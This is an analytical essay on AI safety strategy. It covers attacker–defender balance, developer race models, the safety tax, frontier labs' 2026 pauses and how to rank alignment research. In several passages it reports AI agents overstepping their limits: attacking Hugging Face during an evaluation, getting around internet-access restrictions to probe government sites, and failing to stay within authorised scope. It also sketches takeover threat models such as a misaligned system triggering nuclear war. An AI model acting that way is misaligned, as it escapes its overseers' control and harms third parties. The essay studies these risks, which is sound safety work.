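Defenders traditionally have the advantage on land, where the rule of thumb is that attackers need three times as many forces as defenders at the point where they try to break through. AI and robotics will let both sides use far more weapons, and whether this helps defenders depends on the weapon.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger numbers of missiles to favour the attacker. If a ship fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor stops its target 90% of the time, the ship can expect one hit from ten missiles and ten hits from a hundred, even though it fires ten times as many interceptors in the second case. If it fires two at each missile, and they fail independently, the expected number of hits from a hundred missiles drops back to one. Having more resources therefore helps a lot, but a ship can carry and fire only so many interceptors.

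Defenders may eventually be able to fill the space around a target with drones. Unlike interceptor missiles, drones can hover, coordinate closely and fight several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think larger swarms will help attackers at first and may later help defenders, though they are far from certain of this.

A misaligned system without a robot army would have to build one, which requires factories, materials and energy. Herd worries that it could do so in hiding, but building an army is slow and gives defenders something to look for. Using existing weapons would be faster. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* notes that the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes concentrates on attacks in which a misaligned system sets off a full nuclear war before society has strengthened its defences. Herd considers this less likely because he expects early systems to follow instructions.

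### Persuasion

AI can write convincing propaganda for millions of people or tailor an argument to a single person. Barten and Martin are unsure whether this favours attackers or defenders. Attackers can test many messages and exploit people's weaknesses, while defenders can trace where content came from and give people AI advisers that recognise manipulation.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. This is strong evidence that AI can change what people do as well as what they say. But giving to charity is a much smaller step than betraying an employer or obeying an illegal order, and people may become warier as they learn what AI can do.

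An attacker might need to persuade only one person with the right access. If each of 100 employees could release a dangerous system, and an attacker had an independent 1% chance of persuading each of them, the chance of success would again be 63%. If a release required any two employees to act together, the chance would fall to 26%, and if it required five, to about 0.3%. Requiring several people to act together can therefore protect an organisation even if no individual becomes harder to persuade, as long as the attacker has no single argument that works on everybody.

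### Defenders have to obey the law

An attacking system can steal money, break into computers and blackmail people, while an aligned defender has to stay within the law. Barten and Martin compare the forms a defensive AI might take. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but has little authority outside them. Police can act more widely, but only in their own territory and after someone has broken a law. An army or secret service can act abroad but risks starting a war.

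The hardest case for defenders is a system whose owner denies that it is dangerous, or wants it to take over. Unless the system breaks a law, others may have no right to stop it. Governments could give defensive systems more power, but that would threaten people's freedom. Defenders do have some advantages, since they can raise money openly, work with the authorities and ask the public for help.

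### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that trying to keep dangerous AI systems from everyone indefinitely would probably fail, however intrusive the enforcement, because AI abilities get cheaper. The first system that could help a novice attack a power grid may need a world-class computing cluster, but within a couple of years a similar one may run on a high-end gaming chip.

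Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use it to improve the security of power grids and hospitals, build defensive software with the best models, and plan how to recover from an attack. For biology, she suggests measures such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and factories that can quickly produce new vaccines. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

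The buffer can be too short for defenders to prepare. If they need eighteen months to prepare for an ability that becomes freely available in six, society is exposed for a year. Delaying open release by six months and predicting the ability six months before it appears would eliminate that year of exposure, and Toner supports both measures. Open models are only about four to six months behind the best closed ones, so preparations that take years would have to begin well before the dangerous system exists.

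*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, and that society should reduce the harm a given AI ability can do. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, adds a political reason to make defence easier. He argues that free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He calls for technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to central authorities.

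Some attacks would leave no time to adapt. A nuclear war could be over within hours, and a pathogen could spread around the world before anyone had designed a vaccine. Even a long buffer would not help if nobody foresaw the method of attack. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* adds that during takeoff, a small lead in intelligence could give an attacker a very large advantage. Herd thinks such defensive measures could add months or years of safety but would not stop a superintelligence that can invent new strategies.

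Toner accepts that very fast progress could overwhelm her strategy, and she does not offer it as an answer to AI takeover. The buffer protects against those who obtain an ability later than the leading developers. A misaligned system inside a leading laboratory has the ability from the start, so defenders have no buffer against it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI evaluation, so delaying the model's public release would not have prevented the attack.

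Preparation would still remove some of the means such a system could use. Tyre expects that if defenders repaired most software, made manipulation easy to detect and closed off other quick routes to power, a misaligned system would have to build up resources over months or years. It might trade shares, sell better products or improve its own AI until it could also win a physical war. Defenders would start with most of the world's resources and have time to notice the buildup.

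## Will rivals pay for safety?

Careful developers can keep most of the world's resources on the defending side only if they don't lose the race to careless ones. The forum entry *Alignment tax* describes two approaches that Christiano distinguishes. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them to agree. The other is to reduce it, for example by making existing algorithms easier to align. Researchers must reduce the tax further if competing developers will accept less of it.

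### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to take any value from 0 to *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

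A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second number, *µ*, measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is small, a weak team can overtake a much stronger one by skimping on safety.

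Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same *s*, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* to the team, because its AI succeeds with probability *s* and a rival's success is worth nothing, so the expected gain is ε*s*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster rises by ε, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = 1/2, so both teams choose that level and the chance of disaster is 50%.

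The general solution depends on what the teams know. Write *k* for *en* − *e* + 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/*k* | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) |
| Everyone's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) |

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the table's formulas for the chance of disaster change once *µ* reaches *en* in the first row, *k* in the second and *e* in the third. Beyond those points, the chance of disaster is zero in the first row and *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) in the second. In the third, it is the value in the table plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ).

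The third row follows from what the second-placed team could gain by overtaking. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team has to cut its own to just below *s* − Δ to win. It would then expect to gain about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if the leader wins. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*. With an enmity (*e*) of 1 and a lead (Δ) of 0.1, the leader takes only a tenth of the possible precautions.

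| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Disaster if nobody's capability is known | If each team knows its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because each team is less likely to win and so has less to fear from making its own AI less safe. When capabilities are public, extra teams also narrow the gap between first and second place. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

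Information reduces safety because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, has reason to take fewer precautions than it would if it knew nothing. Without information, it would take the precautions that are best on average. Public information can still be safer than private information when enmity is low, as the third row of the second table shows.

Enmity measures how bad a team thinks losing is compared with a disaster, so it falls if teams come to see the disaster as worse. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it further through shared discoveries, joint projects and mergers. But the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

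### Does holding back lower the danger?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that even an enormous disaster would not deter anyone. His two players are each ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all human intellectual work. Let *V* be its value, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* what a disaster would cost each player, and *π* the chance that the system is aligned. If the winner takes everything, the first to deploy expects

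*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the other expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected cost of disaster is the same for both and cancels out, so each player prefers to go first whenever *πV* exceeds *I*.

Suppose *I* is 1, *D* is 20 and *π* is 80%. A player will rush to deploy if AGI is worth more than 1.25, but it expects a net loss from deploying unless AGI is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 100, the upper limit rises to 26.25 but the lower one stays at 1.25, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

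Good intentions can make this worse. In the same example, a player that believes its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70% would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. Going first would subtract 1 from its payoff but reduce its expected loss from disaster by 2. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Tan proposes making developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate, and having them share the prize. In the example, the loser would need about 44% of AGI's value. The deposit would have to be twice *D*. Tan admits nobody could afford that if *D* is the cost of global ruin, but smaller deposits would still help.

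The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. If waiting persuaded the rival to wait too, or gave both time to make their systems safer, the harm from a disaster would matter again.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow for this. Their two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and the risk of disaster begins when the more capable company gets ahead of it. Each company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on λ, an average rate of disaster if both race:

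- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Greater danger therefore encourages restraint, contrary to Tan's result. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both companies would do better by pacing together. But in one example, if a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. That loss is enough to keep a company racing if it expects its rival to race.

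Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because companies give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If *g* rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. If the danger outside the safe zone were a constant 0.3, companies would race at the lower speed of safety research and keep pace with it at the higher one. Technical research can therefore make an agreement easier to keep even if it doesn't make the dangerous systems easier to align. But if the danger starts at zero and grows steadily as capability pulls ahead of safety, some races remain possible however fast safety research becomes.

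The middle case resembles what company heads have said. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

A third approach considers the cost of checking what AI systems do, rather than the timing of the race. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that computing keeps making AI work cheaper, but checking that work still takes scarce human time. They argue that companies will increasingly profit from using systems nobody has properly checked, because the companies keep the gains while others share the risk.

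| Model | What a developer decides | Effect of a worse or likelier disaster | What encourages safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to trade for speed, once | More caution | Less enmity and usually fewer teams |
| Tan | Whether to deploy before a rival does | No deterrence | Liability and a shared prize |
| Catalini and colleagues | Whether to use AI without checking its work | Little, if others bear the harm | Liability and cheaper checking |
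| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to advance, at every moment | More restraint | Faster safety research and visible progress |

Tan's model fits the last days before a deployment that nobody can stop. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits the longer period in which companies can still watch and respond to each other, so it is the better guide to whether they will pay for safety research beforehand. But it assumes that companies know how dangerous their systems are. A company that thinks the danger is negligible will race regardless of what the others believe.

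### Watching rivals and trusting them

In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of rivals increases the danger because teams can use it only to decide how much to gamble, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company can also use it to catch a rival that breaks the agreed pace. A company that hides its progress until it deploys a model can race until then without rivals responding. If safety research halves its speed and this delay lasts six months, racing would gain it the equivalent of three months' full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, companies keep to the agreed pace only if the delay is short enough. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten it, which supports the first of Amodei's three steps.

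But observing rivals is of limited use when companies do not trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* considers companies that cannot resume once they stop, and that suspect their rival may never stop. They race until disaster if trust is low, and might either stop at once or race to the end if it is moderate. In the moderate case, small improvements in detection speed can do harm, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. Tan expects a similar problem near the end of a race, when a company that is behind may rush out an unsafe system because it sees its rival about to deploy.

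Ordinary people show some of this behaviour too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind led to unsafe choices, as did willingness to take risks. Participants in a game have far less at stake than the head of an AI company, but the result suggests that replacing reckless executives with cautious ones would not be enough to prevent unsafe development.

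Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition might speed up AI development. In his model, three racing companies get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Limiting research at all three companies would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without a limit on speed, would only reduce the chance to about 54%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

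These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project. He sets the strength of competition so that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, rather than measuring it from their behaviour. The comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful than the exact numbers, and is a reason not to rely on a single careful laboratory. The White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race in his model.

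In his model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace, which is a point against secrecy. But real companies publish late and selectively, and openness also helps foreign rivals and anyone who wants to misuse the technology.

### A tax that may peak

In all these models, safety requires roughly the same sacrifice however powerful the technology is. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) lets that sacrifice vary with the technology's power. He measures the safety tax as the ratio of investment in safety to investment in capability, and plots the ratio needed to avoid disaster at each level of capability.

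Some problems need solving only once. Engineers who have error-correcting codes can keep using them to clean up noisy signals with little overhead. Other problems, such as computer security, keep changing as the technology advances. Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to pose both kinds of problem. He expects the tax to start low because weak systems do little harm, rise while researchers are still learning how to make strong ones safe, and later fall to the level needed for permanent precautions. He thinks people's ability to coordinate to pay the tax depends most on how high it peaks, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax finally settles.

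For AI, he guesses that the peak will come when systems are mildly to moderately more intelligent than humans. If so, today's low costs are weak evidence of whether companies will pay when it matters. Training a chatbot with human feedback may be cheap and popular, but making an automated researcher safe could require as much work as building it.

Suppose a stage of development would take six months if a company ignored safety. With the same staff and computers, it would take nine months with a 50% tax and twelve with a 100% tax. A company three months ahead of a rival that ignores safety can therefore accept a tax of up to 50% without being overtaken. If the peak comes after AI has made research much faster, and the same stage takes only one month, a three-month lead covers a tax of 300%. On this calculation a late peak is easier to manage, but only if the company keeps its lead until then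 and safety research speeds up too. If safety work depends on people who need a year to think, the company must wait for them or go ahead without knowing the answer.

The tax's peak and its final level also call for different kinds of agreement. If the tax peaks high but then stays low, the problem is temporary, and a ten-year agreement such as Plan A might cover it. If the tax stays high, careful developers will keep growing more slowly than careless ones and will need protection for as long as the competition lasts. Nobody knows which case applies. Cotton-Barratt notes that when people don't know how hard a problem is, the same spending could leave either a small risk or a large one.

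*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes concentrating most of the tax on the fewer than 1% of tasks that could cause a catastrophe. If safe agents cost ten times as much as ordinary ones, using them for everything would raise costs by 900%, but using them for 1% of the work would raise costs by only 9%. This would make slow, expensive alignment methods far more useful than they look. But dangerous tasks are hard to recognise beforehand. A system that chooses its own steps can turn an apparently harmless assignment into a dangerous one, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

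### Can alignment pay for itself?

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes every precaution slows development. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers have to make their systems safe in at least some respects for them to work in the real world. Companies won't pay for a coding assistant that deletes their files, so making it follow instructions is part of building the product.

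Catalini and colleagues give a stronger version of this argument, in which companies compete to sell safety. As AI work becomes cheap, they expect customers to pay more for assurance that it is right. They expect companies that can check their systems, certify the results and accept liability to gain an advantage over those that can't. They also observe that AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can judge the result in seconds.

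The argument works for failures that customers notice. Suppose a system makes a visible error costing $100 in one task out of every hundred, and causes a catastrophe costing $10 billion in one task out of every billion. On average, the visible errors cost $1 per task and the catastrophes cost $10. But a customer who runs a million tasks will see about 10,000 errors and has only a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and other people would bear most of the $10 billion. The customer will therefore demand fewer errors, and a developer that spends its money on preventing catastrophes instead may lose the sale.

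Commercial pressure could hide the danger by rewarding work that only looks right, as in the robot hand experiment. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the checker may share the first system's blind spots. They favour making companies liable for harm to others and treating the tools for checking AI as public goods. Customers are therefore likely to pay for much of the alignment that makes AI useful, but not for the part that prevents rare or hidden disasters.

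### What companies gave up in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in a way that fits the racing models uncomfortably well. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when every team's capability is public, the leader similarly chooses less safety as its lead over the second team shrinks. By Epoch AI's count, the best released model typically holds first place for about seven weeks, so a significant lead may be rare.

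The change may have been more honest than reckless. A company's pledge to stop even if its rivals continue means little if the company would break it under pressure, and in Gan's model, keeping such a pledge reduces the risk much less than a shared rule would. But the new policy gives the least protection in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If ability doubles every four months, a two-week delay leaves a company about 8% behind where it would have been. That is a real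 setback, but the delay is short next to the 51 extra months in Gan's coordinated scenario.

Anthropic's own pause was similar. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It still released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, so the pause did not stop it from competing, though it may well have made training safer.

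OpenAI's decisions in late September are harder to dismiss. After another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). The length of the pause therefore depends on OpenAI's own judgement of safety. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026).

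Shelving a nearly finished model costs more than delaying an experiment, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 just after Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. So OpenAI was willing to hold back while its rivals went ahead. However, customers, regulators and courts would have noticed GPT-6.1's fault. A company that cared only about profit might also refuse to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions, especially after its earlier agents had broken into another company. The decision shows that visible failures can be expensive enough to stop a release. It is weaker evidence that a company would withhold a model because of a danger that it had inferred but outsiders could not see.

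Meta has been openly sceptical of a joint slowdown. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling in August for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's delay of its own Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta therefore accepts delaying a product it judges unready, but has not accepted a limit that would bind it when it thinks a product is safe.

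All these companies were willing to lose some weeks to fix problems they had already found, but none has yet shown that it would give up its place among the leaders to prevent a problem it had not yet found. A better test would be a pause that began before any public incident and continued after a rival had caught up. OpenAI's September pause could come close if it lasts for months and outside evaluators confirm that it ended because the new safeguards were ready, rather than in response to a competitor's next release.

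## How to judge whether a research direction improves the odds

A safety method that works still has no effect if the developers who matter never use it. Any estimate of a research project's value has to account for the chance that they won't use it, the chance that the research fails, and the harm it might do if it succeeds.

### A formula for the expected gain

These considerations fit into one formula, which adds up a project's value across the different ways the world might turn out:

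expected gain = Σ [*p*(*w*) × *s*(*w*) × *a*(*w*) × *g*(*w*)] − *c*

The symbol Σ is an instruction to work out the product in brackets for each possible world *w* and add the results.

- *p* is the probability of that world.
- *s* is the chance that the research succeeds there.
- *a* is the chance that the relevant developers use the result. If one aligned leader could protect everybody, only the leader has to use it. If a single misaligned system would be fatal, everyone able to build a dangerous system has to.
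- *g* is the gain if they do, in percentage points added to the chance of a safe outcome.
- *c* is the expected harm from side effects, in the same unit.

Because the terms in brackets multiply, one very small number can make a project nearly worthless. A method that would add 10 points and has a 50% chance of succeeding is worth only 0.1 points if there is a 2% chance that the relevant developers will use it.

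Suppose researchers have two finished methods, so *s* is 1 for both, and neither has side effects. The costly method adds 10 points if the relevant developers use it, and the cheap one adds 4. The chance that they use each method depends on the world:

| Method | One clear leader | Many close rivals | An agreed slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly (adds 10 points) | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Cheap (adds 4 points) | 90% | 80% | 90% |

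If these worlds have probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, the costly method adds 10 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 2.3 points on average, and the cheap one adds 3.3. With probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, the costly method adds 5.5 points and the cheap one adds 3.5. Two researchers can agree on how well each method works and still recommend different ones if they disagree about how close the race will be.

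The ranking is also fairly sensitive to the other guesses. In the 30/30/40 case, the costly method loses its advantage if its chance of working is less than about 63% of the cheap method's.

Other work can change these values. If further research made the costly method cheap enough that close rivals would use it half the time, its value in the 10/80/10 case would rise from 2.3 to 5.5 points. Without that research, diplomacy that moved 20 points of probability from close rivals to an agreed slowdown would raise the costly method's value from 2.3 to 3.5, slightly above the cheap method's 3.4. Costly alignment methods and political agreements therefore make each other more valuable.

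Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommend choosing problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. They define importance as how much risk would fall if researchers made substantial progress, neglectedness as how little others have explored the problem, and tractability as how much progress extra resources would probably bring. None of these directly measures whether anyone would adopt the results, though they separately advise researchers to make safety features cheaper. In a related post, Hendrycks and a co-author gave work on AI that avoids gaining unnecessary power high marks for importance and neglectedness. They also wondered what military would want such a system, a doubt that the three marks do not reflect.

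### What would happen anyway

A project adds only what would otherwise have been missing, so its expected gain has to be multiplied by 1 − *n*, where *n* is the chance that somebody else would produce the same result in time. Developers have commercial reasons to look for cheap methods. Suppose they have a 75% chance of finding the cheap method anyway, but only a 10% chance of finding the costly one. In the 10/80/10 case, finding the cheap method is worth 0.8 points and finding the costly one 2.1, which reverses the ranking.

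Hendrycks and Mazeika expect researchers to neglect problems that mainly concern rare disasters, the distant future or harm spread over many people. They also expect researchers to neglect problems that require unusual skills or do not seem respectable. Several of these descriptions fit the dangers that customers will not pay to prevent.

AI systems may also do some of the alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expected them to propose ideas, find problems with those ideas and suggest changes well before they could double the pace of AI research. Anthropic rates Claude as already leading some of the company's research. It may therefore seem sensible to leave some alignment problems until AI can solve them faster.

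Suppose five researchers face a problem that needs 20 researcher-years, and in two and a half years AI will make them ten times as fast. They will finish about two months after that AI arrives if they start today, and about five months after if they wait for it. So two and a half years of early work gain them only three months.

Those three months could still be decisive. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that an AI research assistant is unlikely to help safety research more than it helps AI development generally, because building an aligned system is probably much harder than building an unaligned one. Suppose that, at the old pace, dangerous systems would arrive two and a half years after the assistant. If the assistant also makes their development ten times as fast, they will arrive after three months, and only the researchers who started early will be ready.

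Hendrycks and Mazeika add that safety can be expensive or impossible to build in late. The designers of many early internet protocols did not plan for security, which still causes problems today. They also cite an estimate that developers make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early, but it comes from a 1984 report on buying aircraft, so the figure may not apply to AI.

Finished methods are also useful in a crisis. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". A company that pauses training for two weeks after an accident can adopt a finished method, but will probably not wait for one that needs another year of work.

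### Log odds and lucky worlds

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that it is a mistake for researchers who think disaster is very likely to assume one piece of luck, such as alignment being easy in a particular way, and work only on what would help in that case. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, they have probably guessed wrong about how. Suppose it could be easy in ten ways, each with a probability of 1%. A project that raises the chance of a safe outcome by 20 percentage points in one of these cases improves the overall odds by 0.2 points, while one that raises it by 3 points in all ten improves them by 0.3.

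Christiano advises pessimists to maximise the log odds of success. If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Increasing the log odds by 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.105, which raises a 50% chance by about 2.5 percentage points, a 10% chance by about 0.9 points and a 1% chance by about 0.1 points.

Log odds are useful because they separate a project's effect from a person's general pessimism. An optimist who puts the chance of a safe outcome at 50% and a pessimist who puts it at 1% may agree that a project improves the odds by a tenth. They can then agree on which project to choose, even though the optimist expects it to add about 25 times as many percentage points as the pessimist does. Someone with a single estimate of the danger would rank projects the same way by log odds or by probability, because log odds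 rise whenever the probability rises.

But averaging log odds over several possible worlds can be misleading. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and the chance of a safe outcome is 50% in the first and 1% in the second. Project X raises the log odds by 0.1 in the first world only, and project Y raises them by 0.2 in the second world only. Y raises the average log odds twice as much as X, but X adds about 1.25 percentage points to the overall chance of a safe outcome, while Y adds only 0.11. So the formula should use the gain in each world in percentage points.

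A project that improves the odds by a given proportion raises the probability of a safe outcome most when that probability is close to 50%. Relatedly, Christiano concentrates on cases in which almost everything goes wrong, but he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival comes from worlds where alignment is easier.

### Should research start with the hardest part?

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, judges a project by whether it would solve the problem he expects to kill people if it achieved its own goals. In this problem, which he calls the "sharp left turn", an AI system's abilities suddenly start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but its alignment does not carry over. He compares this to human evolution, which favoured people who reproduced but led to people clever enough to invent birth control.

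One proposal that fails Soares's test is to train AI to be truthful, so that people can ask it whether it is plotting against them. He argues that researchers would first have to know how to keep a very capable system directed at any aim at all. He would consider it an enormous advance if they could build one that reliably made as much diamond as possible, because diamond is a much simpler concept than truth. He had already argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that aiming such a system is harder than deciding where to aim it.

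Soares judged that at least nine of the approaches he reviewed assumed this problem away or tried to go around it, and that only four or five might address part of it. He said he had probably misunderstood some of them, and he praised people for working on other real problems. But he feared "death by problem not assailed", because he thought the problem was of ordinary difficulty and hardly anyone was working on it. If independent attempts each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87% with a hundred attempts but only 6% with three.

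Arithmetic supports his emphasis. Suppose a safe outcome requires researchers to solve two problems, an easy one that they have a 90% chance of solving and a hard one that they have a 5% chance of solving. Their chance of solving both is 4.5%. Guaranteeing a solution to the easy problem would raise this to only 5%, but doubling their chance of solving the hard one would raise it to 9%. Guaranteeing the easy solution is the better choice only if the same effort would raise the chance of solving the hard problem by less than about 0.6 percentage points.

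A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replying to Soares, agreed that people should look for the hardest difficulties but wanted them to be concrete. ARC lists specific ways a system might gain abilities outside its training, such as reasoning about how to think better or designing new algorithms. It then checks whether an alignment method would keep up with them, and focuses on the gaps that known techniques seem least able to close. The researcher thought Soares's idea of the hard part was too vague to guide research, because neither experiments nor formal reasoning had tested it much.

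Rebecca Gorman, whose team worked on image classifiers that recognise ambiguous cases, argued that researchers should start with a smaller version of the alignment problem that they can study now, because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit Soares's essay, doubted that lessons from the smaller problem would transfer to the full one, and compared the two to building a safe bridge and building a safe lift.

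ARC's approach is more useful for choosing projects because researchers can tell what would count as progress on a concrete difficulty. Soares's test is still a good way to check whether a project's gain depends on assuming that the main danger is absent. How much weight the test deserves depends on how likely a sharp left turn is. Suppose one project has a 5% chance of adding 10 points if there is a sharp left turn, and another has a 50% chance of adding 2 points if there is not. The first project is better only if the probability of a sharp left turn is above two-thirds.

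Soares's test also leaves out adoption. He complains that a plan he attributes to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger adds extra steps to an unsolved problem. The plan is to find a training method that makes systems both capable and aligned, and then persuade everyone to use it. But when laboratories are close rivals, somebody has to take those steps, because aligning one laboratory's systems does not make the others' systems safe.

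### The dispute over training from human feedback

Researchers argue most about one side effect, capability spillover, and their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, explains in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work because more ambitious methods, in which AI systems help people judge difficult answers, use many of the same techniques. He also wanted a working system so that researchers could observe how RLHF failed instead of arguing about hypothetical failures.

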